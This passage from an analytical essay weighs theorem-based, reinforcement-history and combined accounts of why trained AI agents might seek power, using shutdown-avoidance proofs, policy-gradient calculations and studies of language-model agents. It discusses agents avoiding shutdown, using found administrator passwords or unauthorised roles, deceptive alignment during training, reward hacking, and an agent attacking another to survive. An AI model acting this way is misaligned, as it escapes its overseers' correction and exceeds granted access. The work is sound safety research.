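The true share can be far above the minimum. Suppose n = 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent can enter the one recurrent state on the next step and stay there, whereas it receives the shutdown reward only once. If the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is better only when its reward is more than ten times the other. This has a probability of 1/20, so the agent avoids shutdown with 95 per cent probability. If it received the shutdown reward at every step, as in the earlier theorems, the probability would be 50 per cent. The difference comes entirely from this modelling choice.

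### The assumptions

The result depends on five main assumptions, besides a finite number of states and actions:

- The agent learns a goal, and a reward function is an adequate description of it.
- Training picks this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Since the paper puts no upper limit on rewards, a uniform draw over the whole set is not strictly possible, but it is enough if all the training-compatible goals in an orbit are equally likely.
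- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new state. If it could, the training record would constrain part of what it gains by surviving.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough for at least one reachable recurrent state to have V above 1.

The fourth assumption is easy to overlook, but the proof fails without it. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −5 and each step in the recurrent state gives −1, with V = 10. Shutdown is better, because staying gives −10 in total. After the swap, shutdown gives −1 and staying gives −50, so shutdown is still better. Developers often subtract a little reward for each step so that an agent finishes quickly. An agent that had learned from this to treat each extra step as a loss could have good reason to stop.

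Tarsney argues that results that rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Krakovna and Kramar make assumptions of both kinds. *The Veto Variable* says their result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it".

### Why past payoffs drop out

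Suppose one migration agent trained on tasks in which disabling the shutdown timer raised its reward in half of the episodes. A second agent never gained from disabling it and lost points whenever it tried. Both now face a shutdown choice in a new state from which they can reach nine suitable recurrent states. If the assumptions hold, the theorem gives both agents the same lower bound of nine tenths. The calculation does not use the payoff frequency, meaning the share of training episodes in which a power-seeking action raised the reward.

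Training still determines which states count as visited and which goals fit the agent's behavior there. But it does not affect the rewards of the new states, and once the agent is in the new state, only those rewards matter to its choice. Someone who holds the reinforcement-history view would expect the two agents to behave differently because the new situation resembles the old ones.

The model loses the resemblance between new states and training states when it simplifies the agent's goal. Krakovna and Kramar first describe a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favors or disfavors, and these outcomes are features of states. A feature such as "still running after the deadline" can occur in both old and new states, so an agent that learned to disfavor it in training would also disfavor it in a new state. Krakovna and Kramar then simplify the goal to a reward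 function, which assigns a separate number to every state. Under a uniform draw, the number for a new state is independent of the numbers for similar states in training.

Taken literally, this leads to strange forecasts. A state includes every detail, so a server with one changed timestamp is in a new state. If the clock never runs backwards, the agent can never return to a training state. Even if the agent had accepted shutdown in a million practice runs, the theorem would still give it a probability of at least nine tenths of avoiding shutdown in the next one. Nobody expects this of a trained network, which usually responds to similar inputs in similar ways. The uniform draw doesn't account for that similarity, and any replacement would have to specify how values learned in one state carry over to another.

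Turner had already imagined a role for past payoffs in the introduction to his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In his scenario, agents learn their own objectives and might prioritize staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because those actions had raised performance in training. He calls the scenario implausibly specific. His theorems, which make up two later chapters of the thesis, do not use this explanation.

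### The dispute between Turner and Krakovna

By the time Krakovna and Kramar's paper appeared, Turner had turned against the approach. In an online exchange with Krakovna, he said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. He objected that the assumptions were unlikely to hold for real networks, which is a stronger objection than saying they might not hold.

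"Probable" is used here in a sense that goes back to the researcher Rohin Shah. An account of an AI system's objective is probable if there is a good argument that the systems we build will have that objective. It is predictive if knowing the objective and the system's behavior in training lets us foresee important parts of its behavior in new situations. Turner accepted that the paper's assumptions would predict power-seeking if they held, but he saw no good reason to expect a network to learn a reward function and maximise its discounted sum.

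He was thinking especially of large language models, the text-trained networks behind most current AI agents. Krakovna replied that the paper assumed standard reinforcement learning and was not about language models. Turner at first saw no formal assumption that excluded them. He later conceded that developers who fine-tune language models commonly add a penalty for differing too much from the original network, and that the paper's model has no such penalty.

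Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, thought Turner was attacking a claim the proof did not rely on. A policy can be optimal for a reward function even if nothing in the network represents that function. Filan compared this to momentum, which is conserved in classical mechanics even if someone labels an object with the wrong momentum. The theorem assumes only that the agent acts as if it were maximising some reward function that fits its training. Krakovna agreed and said she would reword the paper's mention of internal representations, which she had meant in a broad sense.

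Filan's point answers one objection but doesn't address the assumption of a uniform draw. Turner replied that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits an agent's behavior afterwards. He asked how much probability the assumption gave to the behavior in advance, and cited a maze-solving agent whose behavior in new mazes would have been very unlikely under a random draw from the training-compatible set. He preferred the hypothesis that an agent develops motivations tied to whatever obviously accompanied reward in training.

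Krakovna conceded that the goal set does not generally predict how a network will behave in new situations, at least when none of the new states appeared in training. She maintained that it could still predict power-seeking. The theorem does not require knowing the agent's goal if most of the candidate goals favor avoiding shutdown. She also suggested that Turner's reinforced motivations could count as training-compatible goals under a broader definition than the paper's.

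This is a reasonable defense of the general idea, but the fraction n/(n + 1) no longer applies, because it depends on treating rearranged goals as equally likely, and reinforced motivations are a small and unrepresentative part of that set. If training reinforced "finish the job" and "stop when told", the number of recurrent states beyond the shutdown choice does not determine which one will prevail. Krakovna expected an agent with reinforced motivations to show some power-seeking because power-seeking tends to go along with many of the signals that reinforce behavior. That is a claim about what is rewarded during training, and developers could check it in their training logs.

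Turner still thought the probability of power-seeking was reasonably large, and still expected agents with learned goals to find some of the same means useful. But he objected that the paper gave no valid argument for expecting this. Krakovna found his alternative too vague to test against her theorem and asked him to define "motivation".

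## The reinforcement-history view

Turner had once defended the theorems against an objection much like the one he later put to Krakovna. While he was still extending them, Richard Ngo told him in an online discussion that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo gave the example of the optimal policy for humans, meaning the arrangement of neurons that would leave the most descendants. Someone with that brain would probably be born knowing a vast amount, and we can learn nothing from that about how actual people behave.

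Turner answered that developers often use algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy, so people should understand what happens at that limit. He granted that the proofs cover only tabular algorithms, which store a separate value for every state, and that nobody uses these for serious tasks. Ngo replied that hardly any of the proofs apply to neural networks. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the strategy game StarCraft but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

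Turner compared his approach to that of a physicist who first treats a cow as a sphere and then adds back the differences that matter, which gets further than forbidding the simplification. In Ngo's version, the modeller could make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight, so a model that seemed to show it rolling downhill really showed it swallowing the space around it. He meant that an optimal policy for a large environment is a complete list of the best action for every state, which no real agent could compute, and not an idealised form of skill.

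Turner's best reply was that we can predict some things about a capable agent without knowing exactly what it will do. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve when the agent survives, a capable agent can see it too, even if its plans are far from optimal. This is a good answer to the objection that the argument only works for perfect agents. But it still assumes that the agent has a goal and compares plans by how well they serve it, which Ngo also doubted. Networks might learn rules of conduct easily and planning only with great difficulty. In that case, training on almost any reward function would produce agents that score well without seeking power.

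Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been a serious error. In May 2023 he put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal guide to the theorems, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He did not abandon all his claims. When he announced the paper on retargetability under his pen name, TurnTrout, he wrote that its results were informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. He objected to drawing conclusions about the agent that training produces from the reward function that developers write.

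### Reward as a signal that changes the agent

Turner set out his alternative in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argued that reward should not be read as a statement of how good each outcome is, because its role in training is to change the network.

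Turner defines a reward optimiser by its choices. Suppose the migration agent could either migrate the database and get no score, or leave the database where it was and get a full score. A reward optimiser reliably chooses the full score, and it need not have an explicit representation of reward to do so.

Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to show why he doubts that training produces such agents. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever steered the robot towards trash and bins. The robot may eventually learn that the button changes its network, and it may consider pressing the button itself. But pressing would only make it more likely to press again. Its training hasn't strengthened any wish to do that, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to press.

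Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want high reward. He points to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things. He also notes that if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. This is a sound reason not to treat trained agents as reward-seekers by definition, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, since training selects for all three kinds of agent equally.

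The essay also concedes that if training tasks vary widely, from mazes to sonnets, maze-specific habits are strengthened only on mazes, while reasoning about reward could be strengthened on every task. This bears on power because the same holds for anything else that helps across tasks. If spare time, wider permissions and more computing power raise the score on most tasks, an agent that seeks them is reinforced for doing so on most of them.

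Turner, again writing as TurnTrout, later returned to the essay because readers kept asking whether "reward hacking" by language models had refuted it. He thinks the phrase covers two different things. One is specification gaming, where an agent does well in an unintended way, such as by hard-coding the expected answers to a programming test. The other is optimising reward, as when an agent overwrites its own reward function so that it always returns the maximum. He stands by the essay's main claims because, he says, researchers have observed almost only specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model hardly ever altered its reward function.

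Turner has withdrawn an argument he made in 2022, that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the agent would not yet have any idea of reward. People, for comparison, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models are pretrained on text about reward and about AI systems that chase it, so thoughts about reward may already be there for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. The same correction applies to power, because the pretraining text also includes a great deal about stolen passwords and machines that refuse to be switched off.

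### From reward to power

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* explains what reward does to a network, but it still relies on instrumental convergence. Turner argues that an intelligent agent would refuse to press its own reward button because doing so would change its values. That reason applies to most goals, and training need not have rewarded it. In a footnote, his colleague Quintin Pope suggests that an AI would probably want control of the button to protect its values, and describes this as convergent power-seeking. The reinforcement-history view is stricter than the essay because it applies Turner's account of reward to power-seeking itself.

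Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is a critic of this view, but his *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives one of the clearest statements of how this could happen. In what he calls the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power, developers train a model on many tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power is an effective method in many of them. The model then "generalizes the lesson" by acquiring either a plain tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about tasks that leads it to power as a means. It then treats the real world as one more task.

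The two versions imply different behavior on the company's server if the agent finds the administrator's password after it has finished the migration. An agent with the plain tendency might log in anyway, while one that had learned only the way of reasoning would leave the password alone because it would have no use for it.

Amodei objects that this argument is vague and hides many assumptions, mainly that models pursue a single narrow goal and derive everything else from it. He says Anthropic's research has found that models inherit many humanlike personas from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to derive the method from the goal. This is an argument against certainty more than against the reinforcement-history view, which can include methods among the things that reward strengthens.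 His suggestion that a model might be power-hungry because it has absorbed such a persona from fiction is a harder problem for the view, because the tendency would then exist before any reward.

### One update at a time

Whether power-seeking grows in proportion to its payoffs depends on how training turns scores into weights. *Reward is not the optimization target* is about policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE is the simplest. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives a score, REINFORCE changes the weights as follows:

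new θ = θ + α × (R − B) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π(a | s) for the probability the network gave to the action a that it took in state s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the return, B is a baseline, roughly the return the agent usually gets from that state, and the learning rate α scales the step. The update makes the action more likely if the run went better than usual, so that R − B is positive, and less likely if it went worse.

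In the login example, suppose a single adjustable number, z, controls how likely the agent is to use a password it finds. If p is the probability of a login, z is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The starting network logs in 1 per cent of the time, so z is about −4.6. Scores are measured relative to what the agent would have got without the password, so the baseline is 0, and α is 0.5.

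In most practice runs the agent ignores the password, scores 0 and learns nothing about logins. In one run it logs in and gains 1 point. The gradient for a login is 1 − p, or 0.99, so z rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.99, or about 0.5, which raises the probability of a login to 1.6 per cent. If the login had lost the agent half a point instead, z would have fallen by about 0.25 and the probability to 0.8 per cent. The essay also covers newer methods such as PPO, which limit how far one batch of runs can move the policy but rely on the same kind of step.

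The agent usually gets one score for a whole run, and the algorithm applies it to every action in that run. A login that made no difference is reinforced when the run happens to go well and weakened when it goes badly. Over enough runs these changes cancel, leaving only the login's real effect on the score. Training therefore strengthens an action overall only if it goes with better scores than the agent would otherwise have got, even if it often accompanies reward.

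The formula also explains why Turner corrected his essay in November 2022. He had originally written that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and he replaced this with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The update changes whichever weights would make the login more probable, which may not be the weights that produced it. An agent that logged in because it misread an instruction might learn a general link between passwords and logins. If the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, each word is an action, so a good score makes that reasoning more likely too.

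### How steeply the payoff matters

Now let a login gain b points in a share q of the practice episodes, which is its payoff frequency, and cost c points in the rest. In the episodes where it costs points, a grader might notice the login and mark it down. The average advantage of logging in is

Δ = q × b − (1 − q) × c.

Suppose the agent cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart and logs in with probability p. The average change in z per episode is then α × p × (1 − p) × Δ, which has the same sign as Δ whenever p is between 0 and 1. The agent therefore moves towards always logging in if Δ is positive and towards never logging in if Δ is negative.

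With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the two effects balance when q is one third. Given enough training, a payoff frequency of 34 per cent therefore leads to the same policy as one of 90 per cent, and a payoff frequency of 32 per cent leads to the same policy as zero. So the resulting level of power-seeking is not proportional to the payoff frequency.

The penalty that Turner mentioned to Krakovna, for departing from the starting network, softens this all-or-nothing result. It is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the starting network logs in with probability p₀, training now looks for the p that maximises

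p × Δ − β × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The best p is where a small increase would add as much to the penalty as to the score. Setting the slope to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + Δ/β.

The final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the average advantage divided by the penalty. With a starting probability of 1 per cent and β = 0.05, the results are:

| Payoff frequency q | Average advantage Δ | Added log-odds Δ/β | Login rate after training |
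|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | −4 | 0.02% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 2 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 8 | 97% |

Doubling the payoff frequency from 20 to 40 per cent multiplies the login rate by more than 300. Most of the increase comes as the payoff frequency goes from about 41 to 56 per cent, which raises the login rate from 10 to 90 per cent. A developer who measured the login rate at payoff frequencies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would find it below 1 per cent each time, and could easily conclude that payoffs hardly matter.

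With a heavier penalty, the login rate rises less steeply with payoff frequency. At β = 0.5, the same three payoff frequencies give login rates of about 0.7, 1.2 and 2.2 per cent. The login rate rises roughly in proportion to payoff frequency over this range, but not at the extremes. An agent whose logins never produced a payoff would still log in about 0.4 per cent of the time, and one whose logins always did would log in about 7 per cent of the time. The formula assumes one decision per episode and training that runs until the policy stops changing, so the figures illustrate how the login rate varies with payoff frequency and are not forecasts for any real agent.

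### Why pigeons look different

The idea that behavior is proportional to its payoffs comes from research on animal learning. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons choosing between two keys divided their pecks in roughly the same ratio as the food they got from each. If one key yielded 40 portions an hour and the other 20, about two thirds of the pecks went to the first. Psychologists call this the matching law.

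Each of Herrnstein's keys became ready to deliver food after an unpredictable interval and stayed ready until the bird pecked it. A bird that neglected the key that delivered food less often would probably get food when it returned, so it could get more food by visiting both. When each peck instead has a fixed chance of producing food, animals tend to settle on the key with the higher chance. The matching law still holds in that case, but only trivially, because a bird that uses one key gets all its food from that key.

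The practice migrations are like the second arrangement. Ignoring a password doesn't make it more valuable later, so the agent gets no extra reward for spreading its choices. If login rates matched payoff frequencies, the agents in the table would log in 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time. The policy-gradient calculation gives far lower rates for the first two and a far higher rate for the third.

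### What the record has to include

Proportionality can also return because the agent learns when logging in earns a point. Suppose it does so only when a note beside the password permits its use, and that 40 per cent of the practice episodes contain such a note. An agent that can read the note faces two separate decisions. With the note, the advantage is 1 and the formula gives a login rate of almost 100 per cent. Without it, the advantage is −0.5 and, if β is still 0.05, the login rate is about one in two million. Over all the episodes, the agent logs in about 40 per cent of the time, which matches how often logging in earns a point.

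That agent and one that logs in at random 40 per cent of the time are rewarded equally often and log in equally often overall. But on a server where nobody has left a note, the first agent will almost never log in. A record of only how often power-seeking was rewarded would not show this difference, so it has to describe the situations as well.

The size of the payoff matters as much as its frequency. With the payoff frequency still at 40 per cent and no helpful note, raising the gain from 1 point to 1.5 triples the average advantage from 0.1 to 0.3, and the login rate goes from 7 to 80 per cent. If the gain falls to 0.75, the average advantage is zero and the login rate stays at its starting value of 1 per cent.

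These payoffs affect the agent only if it finds them through exploration. The average push on z contains the factor p × (1 − p), which is tiny when logins are rare. Without a penalty, and with α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, an agent that follows the average push needs about 2,200 episodes to go from a login rate of 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If it starts at 0.01 per cent, it needs about 200,000. In a training run of 10,000 episodes, the second agent would log in about once, with more than a one-in-three chance of never logging in. In the essay, Turner recommends taking advantage of such gaps in exploration. Turner says developers should keep an AI's reward button out of reach until the AI can understand the effects of pressing it, so that it doesn't hit the button by accident early on.

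An agent's final login rate depends on the rate in the starting network. The payoffs that raised the login rate from 1 to 7 per cent would raise a starting rate of 10 per cent to 45, and a starting rate of 0.01 per cent to 0.07. Two developers could therefore use identical tasks and graders and get agents whose login rates differ by a factor of more than 600. If Amodei is right that some models may pick up a power-hungry persona from pretraining, a modest payoff could make it dominant.

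Pretraining also affects what the agent learns from each reward. In Turner's example, a person who already runs away from wolves meets a bear. One fright may be enough to teach that person to run from large furry animals in general, because the concept is mostly in place. Similarly, a network that already groups passwords with other kinds of access might learn from one rewarded login to use whatever access it can find, while a network without that grouping might learn only about passwords.

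### Whether the view can be tested

Krakovna's complaint that Turner's alternative was too vague to test is partly justified for the 2022 essay, which contains no equation for how strong a tendency will become. The calculation above supplies one for tasks like those in training. Developers choose β and can measure the starting login rate before reinforcement learning begins. They can estimate the gains and losses in reward by running the same tasks twice, once with the login blocked and once with it forced. The formula then predicts a login rate that they can compare with the trained agent's. If logging in increased reward in 60 per cent of episodes and the agent still hardly ever logged in, someone who holds the view would have to show that training stopped too early, that the agent had learned to distinguish the episodes, or that some other assumption had failed. Developers could check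 each of these explanations.

Turner has also made two predictions and written down how to judge them. He would count the first as refuted if a published result showed that a system, after standard training and without being told to, chose reward over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. To refute the second, the result would have to hold up when researchers removed the influence of stories about misbehaving AI, for example by training a model on data with no text about AI.

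These conditions are clear enough to settle an argument, but they are narrower than Turner's own definition of optimising reward. He says an agent can optimise reward without tampering, for instance by searching for the input that its reward model scores highest. An agent that did only this would not refute his prediction. Both predictions are about reward, so even if they came true, they would not show that power-seeking depends on whether it was rewarded in training.

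Turner warns against relying on an agent's written reasoning as a more direct test. An agent that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may value reward for its own sake, but it may also be pursuing reward to get something else, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase common in texts about AI. A migration agent that writes "administrator access will help" is just as hard to interpret. It may have worked this out on the spot, or it may be producing words that accompanied high scores during training.

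The complaint of vagueness is strongest for new situations. The update rule determines how training changes the weights, and the weights determine what the agent will do on an unfamiliar server. Nobody can work this out by hand for a large network, so a forecaster has to judge which training situations the new one resembles. Someone who makes that judgment after seeing the result can explain anything, including the agents that went on collecting keys they could not use. To make a real prediction, the forecaster has to choose a measure of similarity beforehand, such as how alike the network's internal activity is in the two situations, and accept the result if the measure predicts wrongly.

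## The combined view: rewarded goals pursued by planning

An agent on an unfamiliar server may work out what to do there, a possibility that a forecaster misses by asking only which training situations the server resembles. Ngo raised this point in the same discussion with Turner, arguing that instrumental convergence is about what an agent does after training, when it pursues goals it learned by being trained to increase reward. On the combined view, the agent can therefore seek power the first time doing so would help.

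Turner's later note on that discussion leaves room for this. He wrote that we can learn something interesting from the theorems about an agent's internal utility function (how much it values each outcome) over the concepts it plans with, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. This reading would ease the problem of counting states, because the agent's own concepts would determine which outcomes are distinct. A forecaster would still need to know those concepts and which goals training tends to produce.

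### How a rewarded goal could lead to power

Ngo and colleagues say that a network plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favored outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that learned models of its current situation, of how actions change that situation, and of the reward. Before each move, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the total reward. It can choose a sequence it has never tried if its models predict a high total reward.

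Most AI agents have no separate planning component, but a single network might still plan implicitly. Ngo and colleagues cite a car-racing agent that learned to predict the effects of its actions without being trained to, and navigation agents whose internal representations helped them plan routes in unfamiliar places. They call it an open question how much existing networks plan this way. Their argument depends only on planning becoming much more common, which they expect because planning uses limited data efficiently.

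The combined view assumes that an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal coincides with reward. Graders who often reward convincing falsehoods could therefore teach an agent the goal of being convincing. An agent could also come to care about the recorded score itself, or about something that merely happened to accompany reward in training.

An agent that plans then has a reason to seek power, because power can help it achieve its goal. In Stuart Russell's example, an agent told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Ngo and colleagues point out that survival helps this agent only until the coffee arrives, so they are mainly concerned with goals that cover long periods, large scales or many kinds of task.

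Their paper also allows for the reinforcement-history explanation, in which training reinforces acquiring resources as a goal in its own right. They add in a note that this explanation overlaps with instrumental convergence because whatever raises reward on many training tasks will probably be useful afterwards for much the same reasons. An agent that hoards computing time might do so because training rewarded hoarding, because it has worked out that hoarding will help now, or both. The combined view makes a distinctive prediction only where training did not reward power.

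Planning could also make good behavior in training misleading. Suppose one action would best serve an agent's goal, but graders reward another. If the agent considers only the next step, it takes the action that serves its goal, scores badly, and is changed by training. If it plans far ahead, it may take the rewarded action throughout training, because high scores protect its goal from change and make people more likely to deploy the agent. After training, it can take the action that serves its goal. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment requires an agent that already has a far-reaching goal and understands how its training works, so it cannot explain where the goal came from.

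### Habits and plans

The same act can come from habit or from planning. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) give the example of driving, where a learner plans each gear change but an experienced driver changes gear automatically. A planned, or goal-directed, action depends on what the person expects it to achieve and whether they still want that. Repeated reward forms a habit, which can continue after the person no longer wants its result.

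Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. A model-free learner values an action by the rewards that followed it in the past. A model-based learner uses a model of its environment to predict where an action will lead, and values the action by how much it currently values that outcome.

Gillan and colleagues had 90 people choose repeatedly between two pictures. Each picture led to its own box 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's box 30 per cent of the time, and either box might contain a coin. Suppose someone picks the left picture, gets the right picture's box and finds a coin. A model-free learner picks left again, because picking left led to a coin. A model-based learner switches to the right picture, because it leads to that box more often. The reward for one action has then made a different action more likely, as the combined view requires.

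Gillan and colleagues describe the behavior of a purely model-free learner as "solely predicted by reinforcement history". To predict the behavior of a model-based learner, an observer also needs to know its map. The participants showed signs of both kinds of learning, and those who relied more on the map were better at holding back when one type of coin became worthless, in a test called outcome devaluation.

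*Tell me why* recounts an older experiment by Tolman and Honzik in which rats came closer to using knowledge that reward had not taught them. One group of hungry rats found no food in a maze for ten days. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they soon caught up with rats that had found food from the start, and even ran faster. They had been learning the layout all along, though their only reward was getting out of the maze. Similarly, an agent might learn from its pretraining text what administrators can do, and use that knowledge only when a task calls for it.

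*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects to this parallel, arguing that model-free learning depends entirely on the value of rewards, while real habits persist regardless of their outcomes. The term "model-free" can also mislead when applied to AI. Policy-gradient training is model-free because the algorithm uses no model of the environment, but the network it trains may contain one. We therefore can't tell whether an agent acts from habit or from a plan just because it was trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm.

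### An agent that writes reports

Suppose developers train an agent to write reports and reward it only for finishing them. Each training task comes with a folder of every document the agent needs. The agent can also give itself a role that gives it access to other databases, but these never help during training. After training, a company asks it for a quarterly report that needs sales figures from the finance database. Nobody has told the agent whether it may take the role.

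A forecaster who holds the theorem-based view expects the agent to take the role, because it opens many more outcomes and, if the bridging assumption holds, having those options better serves most goals that fit the agent's training. This reasoning is the same whether or not the report needs the figures.

On the reinforcement-history view, the agent will probably not take the role. If taking it didn't reduce reward in training, doing so had an average advantage of zero, and the agent takes the role as often as the starting network did, say 1 per cent of the time. If the wasted steps reduced reward by a tenth of a point, the earlier formula with β = 0.05 lowers this to about 0.14 per cent. The forecast would change if training had rewarded something similar, such as searching elsewhere for missing documents, but no documents were ever missing in this training.

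On the combined view, the agent has learned to value finished reports and to compare plans by how likely they are to produce one. Suppose it expects a 10 per cent chance that someone will stop it if it takes the role. On a training task, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finishing without the role and about an 86 per cent chance with it (0.9 × 0.95). On the new task, it would have only a 20 per cent chance of finishing without the figures, but about an 86 per cent chance with them. The same goal and reasoning lead the agent to ignore the role throughout training and take it now.

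The three forecasts for the new task, and for a similar one where the folder is complete, are:

| Task after training | Theorem-based view | Reinforcement-history view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report needs the finance data | Probably takes the role | Probably doesn't | Probably takes the role |
| The folder contains everything | Probably takes the role | Probably doesn't | Probably doesn't |

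The combined view's forecast for the complete folder assumes that the agent cares only about the present report. An agent that also cared about next year's reports might take the role in case it became useful.

The forecast for the missing figures is also less certain than the table suggests. The goal "finish the report from the documents provided" fits the training record as well as "finish the report" does. An agent with the narrower goal would not value a report that used the finance database, so it would ask for the figures or leave a gap. Planning does not determine which of these goals the agent has, because it only finds ways to achieve the goal already there.

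Many current agents get part of their goal from the user. Tarsney describes systems in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model makes a plan, and software carries it out. Training then only has to teach the agent to plan and to adopt the objectives it is given. The agent's behavior is easier to forecast because anyone can read the instruction, but "write the quarterly report" doesn't specify whether the agent may take on a role that gives it more power.

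### Doubts about goals

The simplest objection is that learned goals may be too short-term to lead to much power-seeking. An agent that wants to finish one report has a reason to keep its access only for an afternoon. Ngo and colleagues reply that goals often extend beyond the situations in which they were learned. For example, InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Training may favor "follow instructions" over "follow instructions in English" because a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. Similarly, people evolved to seek approval from those around them, and some now seek it from millions of people.

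The French example shows a goal extending to another language, which is very different from a goal extending over years. Ngo and colleagues also cite networks that solve longer problems than those they were trained on, but those problems were algorithmic exercises. Their better reply is that developers may train agents directly on long tasks, such as running a large organisation, in which case far-reaching goals would not depend on chance generalisation.

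They also report an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that highly rational agents will not keep their goals within bounds. An agent that is 99 per cent sure its report has arrived can still gain by making itself 99.9 per cent sure, perhaps by taking control of the mail server. The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. Tarsney makes the same assumption in his proofs but is skeptical of the usual argument that sufficiently optimised agents must maximise expected utility. Even if they do, the extra certainty adds only 0.009 to expected utility if a delivered report is worth 1, so a penalty of 0.01 for the extra steps would be enough to stop the agent.

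Another doubt, which Ngo himself had raised with Turner, is that networks may learn rules of conduct more easily than planning. The report-writing agent might have a rule against using access it wasn't given. Ngo and colleagues answer in their 2022 paper that an agent strongly pursuing another goal will exploit small gaps in such rules. If it wants to make money and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, some of its plans will seem honest to it but not to us. Similarly, a rule against using other people's passwords would not rule out taking a role that needs no password. This answer works if the agent searches through plans and then checks them against the rule, but it is much weaker if the rule keeps the agent from considering unauthorised access at all. Ngo and colleagues accept that, with luck, good goals learned alongside bad ones could prevent serious misbehavior.

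### What language-model agents do and write

The combined view also needs agents that can plan outside familiar domains. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on small mazes written as text. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs where a locked door blocked the way. When there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key.

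In the locked-door runs, the model took a step that was useful only as a means. But the prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model had little to work out. Its behavior with the useless keys looks more like a habit or an association from pretraining text, where keys usually matter. Arghal and colleagues could also recover a rough map of the maze and several planned moves from the network's internal activity, which is better evidence of planning than success alone. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Arghal and colleagues observed that even frontier models did poorly when they could see only part of a maze, which is closer to an agent's position on a company's server. Newer models may do better.

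*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses small subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities in a larger task. The tested models came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most did not fully use their abilities. An agent might therefore fail to work out that the finance role would help, even if it is able to.

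Some agents do write out the whole chain of reasoning. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), an agent in a simulated world was running out of energy and had received no reply from another agent. It reasoned that attacking the other agent for its energy "may be the only way to survive", and announced the attack. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of such trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. The other four models never attacked. These percentages could come from as few as six trials per condition. Survival was also already the agent's stated aim, so the result doesn't show that an agent would derive survival as a goal from a task like writing reports.

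*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that behavior resembling self-preservation can be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit. It also acknowledges that, in the tests, researchers deliberately removed every ethically acceptable way out or nudged the model towards the behavior. Such tests can show that a model can reach the step, but they are poor evidence of how often it would take the finance role when it could ask for the figures instead.

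A means can also become part of an agent's stated goal. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift in language-model agents that managed stock portfolios. The longer the agents had spent on an instrumental goal, the further their final stated goals were from the assigned one. They usually described a mixture, such as a portfolio with both high profits and low emissions. An agent that first sought power as a means might therefore keep seeking it after the original reason had gone, and an observer who saw only the later behavior could mistake the result of planning for a habit.

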